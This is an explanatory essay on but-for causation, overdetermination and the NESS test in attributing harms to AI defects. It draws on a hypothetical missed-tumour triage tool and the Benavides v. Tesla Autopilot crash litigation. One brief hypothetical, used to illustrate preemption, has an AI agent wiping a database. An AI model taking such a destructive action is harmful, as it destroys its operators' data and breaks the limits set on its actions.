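# But-for causation and overdetermination in attributing harms to AI defects

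## What it means for an AI defect to cause a harm

A but-for cause of a harm is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. This is the ordinary test of causation in courts, and accident investigators have largely adopted it. The test can fail when something else was enough to cause the harm anyway. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so under the test neither fire was a cause. Lawyers and philosophers call such a harm overdetermined. The problem matters for AI because people and other programs usually check an AI system's output. When a check fails at the same time as the system, it can be hard to say whether the system's flaw caused the harm.

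A defect is a specific feature or omission of an AI system that someone alleges to be wrong, such as an alert threshold set too high. A claimant who confuses the defect with the whole system can lose. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists what a claimant must prove under it: the defectiveness, the damage and a causal link between them. Leaving aside some presumptions in claimants' favour, a patient who shows only that a hospital was using an AI tool when things went wrong has not shown enough. The legal scholar Tony Honoré illustrated the point in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. If a driver injures someone, it may matter that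 he drove at sixty miles an hour in a built-up area but not that he drove a Mercedes, even though both describe the same drive.

### Defect, factual cause, legal cause

A system can have a defect that did not contribute to a particular harm. Lawyers call the question of whether the defect contributed factual causation, or cause in fact. If it did, legal or proximate causation is the further question of whether the law should impose responsibility for the harm, given how foreseeable it was and what other people did between the defect and the harm.

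A medical case shows that a fault can precede a harm without causing it. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a jury found that a nurse practitioner had negligently failed to diagnose blood clots in the lungs of Laura Doull, who had come to the practice three times with shortness of breath and died four years later. The jury also found that the negligence did not cause her death. Her side's expert had testified that a diagnosis at those visits could have prevented the fatal lung disease. The defence's expert had testified that the disease was already chronic and that an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing, and the jury seems to have believed him. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the verdict.

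Legal causation can be absent even when factual causation is certain. Honoré gives the example of a doctor who negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, so that a child is born who grows up and murders someone. The victim would be alive but for the doctor's mistake, yet no court would hold the doctor liable for the murder.

Some theorists think that only the factual question is really about causes. A 2008 study of causation and proof by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, quotes one of them, the legal theorist Richard Wright, who thinks lawyers use noncausal principles to decide what counts as wrongful and how far responsibility extends. Others doubt that the factual question can be separated so cleanly. Chief Justice Mason of the High Court of Australia objected in 1991 that the separation puts too much weight on the but-for test and wrongly implies that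 value judgments have no part in the factual question. The separation is still worth keeping for AI harms, because deciding whether a missed alert made any difference requires quite different evidence from deciding whether the system's maker ought to pay.

### Compensation, prevention and prediction

People ask the factual question for different reasons. Honoré distinguished between using causal inquiry to predict what will happen, to explain what did happen, and to fix responsibility for it. Courts mostly want to fix responsibility, since someone may have to pay compensation. Accident investigators look for explanations that will help prevent the next accident, and the ATSB deliberately leaves blame out of its criteria. Someone evaluating an AI system before release wants to predict how often a given flaw would lead to harm across many future uses.

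Civil courts, criminal courts and accident investigators require different levels of proof of causation. In a civil case, the claimant generally has to show that causation is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50 per cent. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which American studies cited by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) put at 90 per cent or more. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as one without which the accident, its consequences or another contributing factor would probably not have occurred, where "probably" means a likelihood of at least 66 per cent.

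Suppose the evidence shows a 60 per cent chance that a correct alert would have saved a patient. A civil court could find that the missed alert caused the death. An investigator working to the ATSB's standard could not call it a contributing factor, but could report it as an "other factor that increased risk". The bureau uses that heading for hazards that probably did not contribute or whose contribution is unclear from the evidence. A prosecutor would fail to prove causation. All three findings are correct under their own thresholds, but a reader who does not know those thresholds will think the findings conflict.

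Courts and investigators look for an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event, whereas an evaluator can work with general tendencies. The ATSB gives the example of an engine type in which 51 per cent of failures come from a manufacturing problem. That figure alone would not be enough to conclude that the next failure had the same origin, and an investigator would want evidence from the engine in question. But someone estimating the failures to expect in the next thousand engines may need only the figure.

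### A missed tumour in three versions

A hospital uses an AI tool that examines scans and puts suspicious ones on a list. The tool's alert threshold is too high, so it fails to flag one patient's scan, which shows a tumour. The radiologist never opens the list. Treatment comes too late and the patient dies. In this example, A stands for the missed flag, R for the unopened list and H for the harm, which is the patient's death.

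In the first version of the case, the hospital relies on the list. Nobody looks at a scan promptly unless the tool flags it and the radiologist opens the list. The harm (H) therefore occurs if the tool fails to flag the scan (A) or the radiologist fails to open the list (R), which can be written as H = A or R.

| Tool misses the tumour (A) | List stays unopened (R) | Patient dies (H) |
|---|---|---|
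| no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes (what happened) |

To apply the but-for test, we start from the bottom row, where both failures occur, and correct one at a time. The patient still dies if the tool works but the list stays unopened, or if the list is opened but the tool raises no flag, so neither failure is a but-for cause. The tool's maker can truthfully say that nobody would have read a flag, and the hospital can truthfully say that there was no flag to read. This assumes that the radiologist would have ignored the list whatever was on it. If a flag would have set off an alarm that brought the radiologist to the screen, the missed flag is a but-for cause.

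In a different workflow, the radiologist reads every scan without consulting the tool, and the tool sends anything it flags to a second doctor, who would act on it. The tool and the radiologist both miss the tumour. R now stands for the radiologist's own miss, and the harm requires both failures: H = A and R.

| Tool misses the tumour (A) | Radiologist misses it (R) | Patient dies (H) |
|---|---|---|
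| no | no | no |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes (what happened) |

If either failure had been corrected, the patient would have lived, so each is a but-for cause. The maker no longer has the excuse it had in the first version, even though the tool may have the same defect and have made the same mistake.

In the third version, the tumour was untreatable before anyone took the scan, and an earlier diagnosis would not have extended the patient's life. If it would have, the lost months would be a different harm.

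| Tool misses the tumour (A) | Radiologist fails to catch it (R) | Patient dies (H) |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes (what happened) |

Again the missed flag is not a but-for cause, and this time that result seems right. This is the situation that the defence's expert described in *Doull*. But the test gives the same result in the first version, where correcting both failures would have saved the patient, as it does here, where correcting both would not have. A test that considers one factor at a time cannot detect that difference. Much of the later theory is an attempt to account for it, including the NESS test, under which a factor counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm.

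### Safeguards in series and independent safeguards

The first two versions differ in how the hospital arranged its safeguards. In the first, the safeguards are in series, so the tumour is missed if any of them fails. In the second, either safeguard can catch the tumour on its own.

The pattern holds for any number of safeguards. If five are in series, so that any single failure causes the harm, a failure is a but-for cause only when it is the only one. If two or more fail, none of the failures is a but-for cause. With five independent safeguards, the harm happens only if all five fail, and then every failure is a but-for cause. So of the two arrangements, only safeguards in series produce overdetermined failures. "Independent" here refers to how the safeguards are connected, not to statistical independence. A faint tumour may make the tool and the radiologist likely to miss it together,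 but each miss is still a but-for cause if correcting it alone would have saved the patient.

Uncomfortably, someone else's carelessness in a causal chain can keep a defect from counting as a but-for cause. A tool with a bad threshold is a but-for cause of deaths in a hospital where radiologists open its list, but not in one where they leave it unopened, because a better threshold wouldn't have prevented the deaths there.

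Real radiology software tends to mix the two arrangements. The US regulation on triage software for scans, which FindLaw reproduces, describes a device that notifies clinicians of urgent cases, removes no case from the reading queue and leaves ordinary reading as the default for all of them. One such product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, looks for fluid or air around the lungs on chest X-rays, and images with no findings go to routine review, according to the clearance summary on Innolitics. This is close to the second arrangement, but the notification is itself a small chain because someone has to open it. Suppose such a tool misses a tumour, nobody is watching the notifications, and the ordinary reading also misses the tumour. Only the ordinary reading is then a but-for cause. Correcting the tool would not have helped unless someone was also watching the notifications, since the tumour would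 have been caught only if the tool sent a notification and someone read it.

### Many causes, sufficient causes and omissions

Harms ordinarily have many causes, which is easy to confuse with overdetermination. In *Doull*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explained that a harm can have any number of but-for causes and that a defendant need only be one of them. It rejected the plaintiffs' argument that no single cause could be the "but-for" cause when there were several possible causes, and that the jury therefore needed a different test. AI harms usually have several but-for causes. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, compares them to a brick that falls on a pedestrian, which may be due to gravity, a flaw in the building and the route the pedestrian chose that day. If any one of these had been absent, the brick would not have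 hit the pedestrian.

Michael Moore distinguishes ordinary causation from overdetermination in the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. In the ordinary case, every factor is necessary for the harm and they are sufficient only together, as in the second version of the tumour story. In overdetermination, each factor is sufficient by itself, so the harm needs at least one of them but no particular one, as in the first version. Moore reports that when two fires were each sufficient to cause the damage, courts refuse to accept that neither caused it, though some philosophers, including David Lewis, have been less sure of their intuitions.

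In preemption, a related problem, one factor produces the harm before another, also sufficient, can take effect. Honoré's example is a victim who swallows a lethal dose of poison and then dies of a wound before the poison works. Similarly, an AI agent might wipe a database at noon when a failing disk would have destroyed the same data at one o'clock. The agent's action is not a but-for cause of the data being gone by evening, but almost everyone would still say that the agent destroyed it. Wright explains in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001) that when two fires reach a house one after the other, the later fire is never actually sufficient to burn it down, because the house is no longer standing when that fire arrives.

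The failures in the tumour story, unlike the fires and poison, are omissions. To cause a harm by omission is to fail to do something that would have prevented it. The but-for test counts too many omissions as causes. As Moore notes, it makes the absence of Martian spaceships a cause of the Spanish Armada's defeat. To limit this, courts generally impose liability for an omission only where someone had a duty to act.

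Moore also holds that one omission cannot preempt another. On this view, the two failures in the first version overdetermine the death, even though the tool failed first and might seem to have left the radiologist nothing to neglect.

That classification could matter a good deal in court. Moore finds that courts always impose liability when two wrongful acts were each sufficient for the harm, but mostly do not when two wrongful omissions were each sufficient. Redescribing the maker's part as an act, the sale of a badly calibrated tool, would not necessarily help a claimant, since Moore reports the same reluctance about acts that merely disable a safeguard. Honoré had the opposite intuition about omissions. If two contractors each fail to deliver essential supplies and the building is late, he thought it clear that both should be responsible for the delay. This disagreement applies to an AI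 tool that misses a tumour while nobody is looking at its list.

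## How the but-for test is applied to an AI defect

In the tumour story, each failure had an obvious correction, with the tool raising a flag or the radiologist opening the list. In a real dispute, the two sides usually disagree about what a corrected system would have done and how the people using it would have behaved. Applying the test then takes five steps: naming the defect, choosing a counterfactual baseline (what to imagine in the defect's place), deciding which other facts stay the same, predicting the outcome, and comparing that prediction with the standard of proof.

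### The five steps

If a plaintiff claims that the alert threshold on the hospital's tool was too high, the court can ask whether a lower threshold would have prevented the harm. It can't ask this kind of question about a claim that the tool "wasn't good enough", because that claim doesn't specify what to correct. Naming the threshold also helps everyone identify the relevant evidence, such as the score the tool gave this patient's scan.

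It is harder to choose the baseline, which is the threshold the tool would have had without the defect. The maker could have lowered the threshold to many different values, and a claimant who picks one just low enough to catch this tumour has assumed that the defect caused the miss. A fairer baseline is the threshold the tool ought to have had, chosen without knowledge of this patient. If the scan would still have fallen below that threshold, the defect was not a but-for cause of the miss.

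For a claim about a defect, the natural baseline is the same system with that defect repaired and nothing else improved. Other baselines don't isolate the defect. Removing the tool shows whether the hospital's decision to use it caused the death. That decision may have caused it even if the tool worked as designed, because radiologists without a list might have read every scan promptly. Substituting a human reader shows whether automation made the difference, and substituting a competitor's tool shows whether the hospital should have bought that one. If every other tool on the market would have missed the tumour, a competitor's product would not have saved the patient, but a repaired version of this one still might have.

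Facts that don't depend on the defect, such as the size of the tumour and who was on duty, stay as they were, but anything the defect caused can change. This includes habits that the tool shaped, which are harder to account for. A lower threshold would have produced more false alarms for months beforehand, and a radiologist with a longer list of alerts might have opened it less often.

The prediction is nearly always a probability, so the civil standard of proof becomes

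P(no harm, if the defect had been repaired and the other facts had stayed the same) > 0.5

### The crash on Card Sound Road

A lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, involved this kind of reasoning about several alleged defects in one system. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided what the jury would hear.

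On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road. Autopilot combines automatic steering within the lane with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead, and the driver is supposed to supervise it at all times. It capped the car's speed at 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached about 62 mph, which overrode the cap but left the automatic steering on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign, ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

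The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about eleven seconds at that speed, if he had been watching.

In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. Each lockout, known as a strikeout, followed three warnings and lasted for the rest of the drive. But pulling over and shifting into Park and back counted as starting a new drive, and on average McGee had Autopilot running again after two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

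*Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on the CarComplaints website, reports that Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo settled with McGee and went to trial against Tesla. They alleged that Autopilot was defective because it let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, monitored their attention poorly, and neither warned of nor braked for obstacles it had detected.

### One crash, six baselines

Tesla (2025), in a motion asking Judge Bloom to set aside the verdict, argued that no car in the world could have prevented this crash in 2019. This argument uses competitors' systems as the baseline, and the but-for test seems to give a different result with other baselines.

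| In place of Autopilot as it was | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| An attentive human driver | No crash or a milder one, as both sides agreed |
| McGee driving with no automation | Disputed |
| The same car, with Autopilot unavailable on that road | Disputed, for the same reasons |
| The same car, warning or braking for what it detected | No crash or a slower one, according to the plaintiffs' expert |
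| A 2019 Mercedes, Subaru or Volvo | A crash, according to Tesla's tests |
| A 2019 Cadillac with Super Cruise | Super Cruise would not have run on that road, so McGee would have been driving himself |

Even the competitor baseline depends on which competitor one picks. Cadillac's system worked only on controlled highways. Tesla replied that Cadillac's was a poor comparison because it was hands-free, and that more than 70 other models had driver assistance without such a restriction.

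Other manufacturers' cars are good evidence about whether the Tesla was defective, because Florida law requires juries to consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture. They are weaker evidence about causation, because someone who says that Autopilot should have been unavailable on Card Sound Road is claiming that McGee would then have been looking at the road, not that any car would have stopped by itself.

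### No restriction to suitable roads

Tesla's manual said the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads. The company could have made Autopilot unavailable on other roads, as one of its experts admitted, but chose not to.

If this defect were corrected, McGee would be on the same road without Autopilot, still with his phone and his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he could still have sped and crashed. Drivers without Autopilot also run the same stop sign. One of the experts, the autonomous-systems specialist Mary Cummings, agreed that it would be speculative to say whether he would have been using his phone.

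Without automatic steering, McGee might well have looked down for less time. The District Court noted that he would have had to keep his hands on the wheel more or risk leaving the lane. That would have given him a reason to leave the phone on the floor or to look up sooner. If he had drifted off the road before the junction, he would still have had an accident, but it probably would not have harmed the two people beside the Tahoe.

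Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, admitted that he was speaking hypothetically about what McGee would have done. Judge Bloom still let the jury hear him. She thought it reasonable to infer that a man driving manually would have been more engaged, and Moore did not have to rule out every other possibility. Tesla answered that McGee knew the road and had stopped at that sign dozens of times by pressing the brake himself. That counts against the idea that Autopilot had made him careless, though his 23 strikeouts in three months support it. The two sides disagree about what McGee would have done in a car that behaved differently, which no vehicle log could settle.

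### Weak driver monitoring

The car measured McGee's attention by the force of his hands on the steering wheel. If the alleged defect is that it was too slow to warn a driver who let go, then correcting it would have changed nothing, as Tesla argued, because the car detected his hands on the wheel throughout the last twenty seconds. But Cummings also pointed to a different defect, arguing that hands were the wrong thing to measure and that a camera watching McGee's face would have detected his inattention faster. The District Court called it "precisely the problem" that McGee had his hands on the wheel and was still not paying attention. Whether the position of his hands defeats the claim or supports it therefore depends on how narrowly the defect is described.

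Moore proposed another fix, which was to suspend Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. McGee had a strikeout earlier on the same drive, so under that rule he would have been without Autopilot at the junction. Tesla pointed out that if the rule had applied from the day McGee bought the car, it would also have changed the previous three months, which Moore had held fixed. Nobody can say whether McGee would still have had a strikeout on that drive.

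Judge Bloom called the objection persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh, because expert evidence must be reliable but need not be certain. She answered a related objection by reasoning that either the threat of losing Autopilot for a week would have made McGee more careful, or he would have kept misusing it and much more likely have been suspended from using it that day.

The reply covers both possibilities, but it doesn't show that the total passes one half. Let *s* be the probability that McGee would have been under suspension, *a* the probability that he would then have avoided the crash, and *b* the probability that he would have avoided it if he was still using Autopilot but more warily. The probability that the one-week rule would have prevented the crash is

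*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

With invented figures of 0.5 for *s*, 0.6 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, the total is 0.55 and the plaintiffs succeed, but if *b* is 0.3, the total is 0.45 and they fail. The evidence for *b* was thin. Moore relied on McGee's evident dislike of being without Autopilot, and on informal conversations with owners of Teslas that had a similar lockout, which he called an "empirical study". The judge agreed with Tesla that the conversations were not an empirical study, but accepted them as part of his experience. She added that Tesla had since adopted a one-week suspension, so it could not easily argue that there was no evidence such a policy affects drivers.

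The plaintiffs also had a finding by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, that Autopilot's controls did not sufficiently ensure that drivers paid attention. This finding about drivers in general makes the plaintiffs' account of the crash more plausible, but it does not show what McGee would have done with better controls.

### No warning and no braking

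The third counterfactual depends least on McGee's psychology, because a car can brake for an obstacle even if its driver doesn't look up. Moore testified that an alarm or braking at the moment of detection would have left enough time to avoid the crash or at least to reduce the speed of impact considerably. A slower crash would satisfy the test if Benavides Leon would have survived it, since the harm in question is her death, not the collision. The District Court thought one could infer without further evidence that an alarm or braking would probably have prevented the collision.

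It is hard to say what the repaired car would have been. According to Tesla, the systems of the time reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and the car had detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", which gathers data for future features and can't brake or steer. If so, repairing the car would have meant adding a new capability, which might have made it brake for things that weren't there. Moore himself thought the angle of the Tahoe, the lighting and the car's speed had probably contributed to the lack of a response. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed independently. If it had failed independently, repairing Autopilot alone would not have fixed the braking.

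Florida law partly relieved the plaintiffs of this problem. Under one of its tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the plaintiff need not present a workable alternative design. The baseline is then a car that does what consumers expected, whether or not anyone had built one.

Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a 2019 Mercedes S560, Subaru Legacy and Volvo S60 to provide a baseline from competitors' cars. Judge Bloom excluded the first set of tests, in which the cars approached a target from behind in daylight at 25 mph, because they were too unlike the crash. She admitted a second set, run at night at about 60 mph towards the side of a vehicle, and a third in which a robot drove towards a stationary black 2010 Tahoe behind road signs near a flashing red light. Harrington kept the cars' driver assistance switched off in all the tests.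 Whether this matched the conditions of the crash depended on how much of Autopilot McGee had disabled by pressing the accelerator. The parties disputed this, and so disagreed about which facts the but-for comparison should hold fixed. The judge left the dispute over Autopilot to the jury.

### Training, beta software and an unread manual

The District Court excluded some of Moore's opinions, including his opinion that Tesla had increased the risk of the crash by giving new owners too little training. It excluded this one because he had not explained what the training lacked, what it should have included or why more of it would have helped. In the terms used here, he had named a defect without a baseline. The court allowed Cummings to testify on the same subject because she had supplied one. She argued that McGee had received no training and believed that the car would avoid collisions, and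 that a driver who knew its limits would have behaved less negligently. However, McGee also testified that he knew the car would not stop at stop signs, which weakens her argument.

Moore's opinion that it was risky to let customers drive with "beta" software failed for a similar reason. He did not explain what Tesla meant by "beta" or why beta software would be more dangerous. Removing the label would not change how the car drove. Cummings could still discuss beta software, but only because Tesla had not challenged her on it.

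The warnings in the owner's manual raise a similar problem to the list that nobody opened. McGee had never read them, so better wording would have changed nothing. In Florida, an inadequate warning ordinarily can't be the proximate cause of an injury if the person it was meant for did not read it. The plaintiffs instead argued that the manual was defective because it was available only on the car's touchscreen and was hard to get at. Judge Bloom allowed that claim to go to the jury. Tesla later pointed out that McGee hadn't read the paper manuals for his other cars either. This is a strong reply because it bears directly on whether a more accessible manual would have made any difference.

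### The ruling on causation

Before trial, Tesla asked for judgment, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. The District Court stated the rule that a defect causes an injury only if the injury would not have occurred but for the defect. It also required evidence that the defect was more likely than not a "substantial factor", a phrase historically tied to the legal exceptions to the but-for test. A mere possibility was not enough, and Tesla would win if the probabilities were evenly balanced.

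Judge Bloom held that the plaintiffs had enough evidence for a jury to find that Autopilot's design had led McGee to rely on it too much, and that he would probably have been paying more attention if Tesla had reduced that danger. She left the question of causation itself to the jury. She conceded in a footnote that no design change could guarantee that he would not have reached for his phone, but the plaintiffs did not have to rule that out with certainty. She dismissed a separate claim that the car had a manufacturing defect, since nothing suggested that it differed from Tesla's intended design.

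### The driver's fault and a crash that would have happened anyway

In its post-trial motion, Tesla called McGee the "sole cause" of the crash, combining two arguments. One is that he sped, looked away, knew that he was responsible for the car and would have avoided the crash if he had watched the road. Nobody disputes this, and it shows that his inattention was a but-for cause, but not that it was the only one. If the crash required both an inattentive driver and a car that failed to intervene, correcting either failure would have prevented it, as with the tumour that the tool and the radiologist each missed independently. Moore claimed that any one of several changes would also have prevented the crash. If he was right, Tesla's failure to make each of those changes was a but-for cause. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes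 McGee's distraction as a but-for cause of the crash, though the jury still held Tesla liable.

McGee's inattention is part of the plaintiffs' causal argument about the road restriction and the driver monitoring, because they say Autopilot encouraged it. Evidence of how inattentive he was therefore does not rebut that argument.

Tesla also argued that McGee would have hit the Tahoe anyway. It said he would have gone after the phone with or without Autopilot, a camera would not have stopped him, and no braking system of the time would have saved the people he hit. This argument would defeat the claim if it were correct, because if the same harm would have happened without a particular defect, that defect was not a but-for cause, however bad it was. The plaintiffs had the burden of proof, so Tesla did not have to prove the argument.

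### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's share of those sums is $42.57 million, and $200 million in punitive damages brings its total to about $243 million.

The 33 per cent is a share of fault, not the probability that a defect caused the crash. A probability that low would have left Tesla owing nothing. The but-for test cannot produce such a share, because it gives only a yes or a no for each factor. The verdict also doesn't show which defect mattered, so it would be wrong to cite the case as a finding that, say, the missing road restriction caused the crash. Tesla complained that nobody could determine which of the plaintiffs' theories the jury had accepted, and asked for a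 new trial if even one of them lacked support.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida (No. 26-10858). The appeal was pending on July 9, 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm and policy centre, filed a brief supporting Tesla. The brief concerns only the punitive damages, so the court could accept all of it and still leave the finding on causation unchanged.

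### How people divide blame between driver and car

Experiments on shared control give some context for a split of two to one against the driver. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which two "drivers", human or machine, shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants put more blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants put less blame on the machine. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with the makers of faulty automation.

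The 67 to 33 split fits that pattern, but $200 million in punitive damages is hard to describe as lenient toward the maker. Liu and Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found a bias in the other direction, with people judging a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equivalent crash caused by a human. Each of those crashes involved an error by only one party, so the finding is compatible with the earlier pattern, which concerns errors by both.

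Who the victim was may also matter. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver suing Tesla had been drinking and the jury put no blame on the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. There are too few verdicts to say how much of the difference in outcomes this explains.

In experiments where a human and a machine share control of a car, one driver may make a dangerous error that the other fails to correct. Either could have saved the pedestrian, so both errors are but-for causes. Participants still blame the machine less, so their judgments of blame depend on more than whether the harm would have happened without each error.

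## When another factor was enough on its own: the NESS test

The lawyers in the Key Largo case argued over what would have happened in a different car. In the example of the two fires that merge and burn down a house, everyone can agree that either fire alone would have destroyed it, yet the but-for test counts neither as a cause. Wright thinks it absurd to conclude that neither fire contributed. In *Corey v. Havener*, a 1902 Massachusetts case, two motorcycles roared past a horse-drawn wagon at the same moment, one on each side, and the horse bolted. The court held that both riders had contributed to the injury, although either motorcycle might have been enough to frighten the horse.

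To apply the NESS test, one first looks for a group of facts that was enough to produce the harm, rather than starting by imagining the suspected cause away. One then checks whether that group would have been enough without the suspected cause.

### From Hume to Wright

The idea behind the test goes back to David Hume, who held that people never observe a causal force directly but learn about causes by seeing one kind of event regularly follow another. John Stuart Mill added that several different sets of conditions can each be enough for the same effect. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré turned this into a legal test in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*, but with restrictions. They seem to have assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the harm or enough to produce it without the competing causes. They also would not apply the test where one person merely gave another the opportunity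 to do harm, which would exclude many cases of AI misuse.

The philosopher John Mackie published a similar idea in 1965. His INUS condition is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. For example, a short circuit that burns down a house is an INUS condition because it needs something nearby to burn and other things could have burned the house down instead. Wright and the German legal scholar Ingeborg Puppe pointed out in 2016 that Hart and Honoré came first, although people often credit Mackie with the NESS test. They also pointed out that Mackie used INUS conditions only to describe general causal laws. He kept the but-for test for particular events.

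In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), Wright dropped Hart and Honoré's restrictions and defended the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") as a complete account of factual causation. He developed it in a 1988 article on probability and proof, tightened the wording in 2001, and answered his critics in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (2011).

### The test step by step

Under Wright's 2001 version of the test, a condition contributed to a harm if some set of actual conditions was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without that condition, and not otherwise. To show that something was a cause, one therefore has to find a set of conditions that passes three checks:

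1. Every condition in the set actually existed, including the suspected cause.
2. Together, the conditions were sufficient for the harm.
3. Without the suspected cause, the rest of the set would not have been sufficient.

For the fire that came from the east, the set contains that fire, enough fuel between it and the house, oxygen, the absence of a downpour, and a house still standing when the fire arrived. All of these conditions were present, and together they were enough to burn the house. Without the eastern fire, the remaining conditions in the set would not have been enough. So the eastern fire was a cause, and by the same reasoning, so was the western fire.

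The third check excludes irrelevant facts. If the person who started the fire had a pink ribbon in her hair, the set would still be sufficient with the ribbon added, but it would also be sufficient without it.

Although the western fire is left off the list, it still burned, so one has to check that it didn't interfere with the eastern fire, for instance by burning the house down first. Wright complains that some of his critics misread the test by treating a factor left off the list as if it had never existed.

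In the tumour story, when the hospital relies on the tool's list, the set for the missed flag contains a treatable tumour, a hospital where nobody looks promptly at an unflagged scan, and the absence of a flag. These were enough for the patient to die, and without the missed flag they would not have been. A matching set contains the unopened list. Both failures pass, whereas under the but-for test neither did. (Wright himself would not stop there, because both failures are omissions.)

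If the tumour was already untreatable, it was enough by itself to cause the death. Adding the missed flag to the set changes nothing, so the flag fails the third check. The NESS test can therefore separate the two situations that the but-for test could not, but only if the list specifies whether the tumour was treatable. "A tumour that kills unless someone treats it" is also true of an untreatable one, and using that description could make the missed flag look necessary again.

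### Poison, then a bullet

Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Wright discussed this kind of case in 1985, and the names come from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018). The poisoned tea and Pamela's drinking it seem to be a set of conditions sufficient for her death, which would make Claire a cause of it even though Pamela died from the shooting.

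Wright answers that the set must include everything that death by poisoning requires, such as the victim still being alive when the poison takes effect. Pamela wasn't, so the shooting ran to completion and the poisoning didn't. The same reasoning rules out the failing disk as a cause of the database's loss, because an AI agent had already wiped the database when the disk would have destroyed it. Wright accepts that both the poisoning and the shooting would have been causes if the poisoning had run to completion at the instant the bullet struck.

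Part of the investigator's task is therefore to find out which process actually led to the harm, and logs can often show that. Wright and Puppe consider this an advantage over the but-for test, which invites speculation about events that never happened. They ask how fast a driver who was going ten miles an hour over the limit would otherwise have been going, or whether he would have been playing golf instead. But the NESS test still needs a counterfactual baseline. Wright asks whether the negligent aspect of someone's conduct contributed to the harm, and he defines that aspect as the smallest change that would have made the conduct non-negligent, so someone still has to decide what alert threshold would have been acceptable.

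### The trouble with "sufficient"

Halpern, a computer scientist, objects that Wright never defines "sufficient". If the tea was poisoned and Pamela drank it, she will end up dead, because either the poison kills her or she is already dead when it takes effect. The set is therefore sufficient for her death without the condition "she was alive when the poison took effect", and Wright no longer has a reason to exclude the poison.

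If the set must contain everything that death by poisoning requires, it is hard to know when the set is complete. Some people might be immune to the poison, so the set must include the fact that Pamela was not. There might be an antidote, so the set must also include the fact that nobody gave it to her. Halpern (2008) had already made this objection in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* and proposed a definition of sufficiency that uses formal causal models.

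In *Causation and the Law* (2001), the philosopher Richard Fumerton and the legal scholar Ken Kress, both University of Iowa professors, raise a similar objection with a different argument. They use Wright's example of a ship that could not reach port because a collapsed bridge blocked the river. Another bridge had collapsed farther upstream. Wright said that the upstream bridge was not a cause of the delay because the ship never got to it. But the upstream blockage, the ship's position below it and the lack of another route together guarantee that the ship won't reach port. All three conditions were present, so the upstream bridge passes the test.

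They object that facts can guarantee an outcome without producing it. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun together guarantee the pole's height, but the shadow doesn't make the pole that tall. Wright could require that the set be *causally* sufficient, but then he would be using causation to define causation.

Wright replied that he had always meant causal sufficiency. A causal law runs in one direction, from conditions to effect, and every element of it must actually have existed in the particular case. This deals with the shadow and upstream bridge examples, but it doesn't answer the charge of circularity. That charge matters most to a philosopher who wants to know what causation is. A court already knows roughly how poison and bullets kill, and can use that knowledge to check whether the process was completed in a particular case. Fumerton and Kress themselves allow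 that the revised account could still be valuable.

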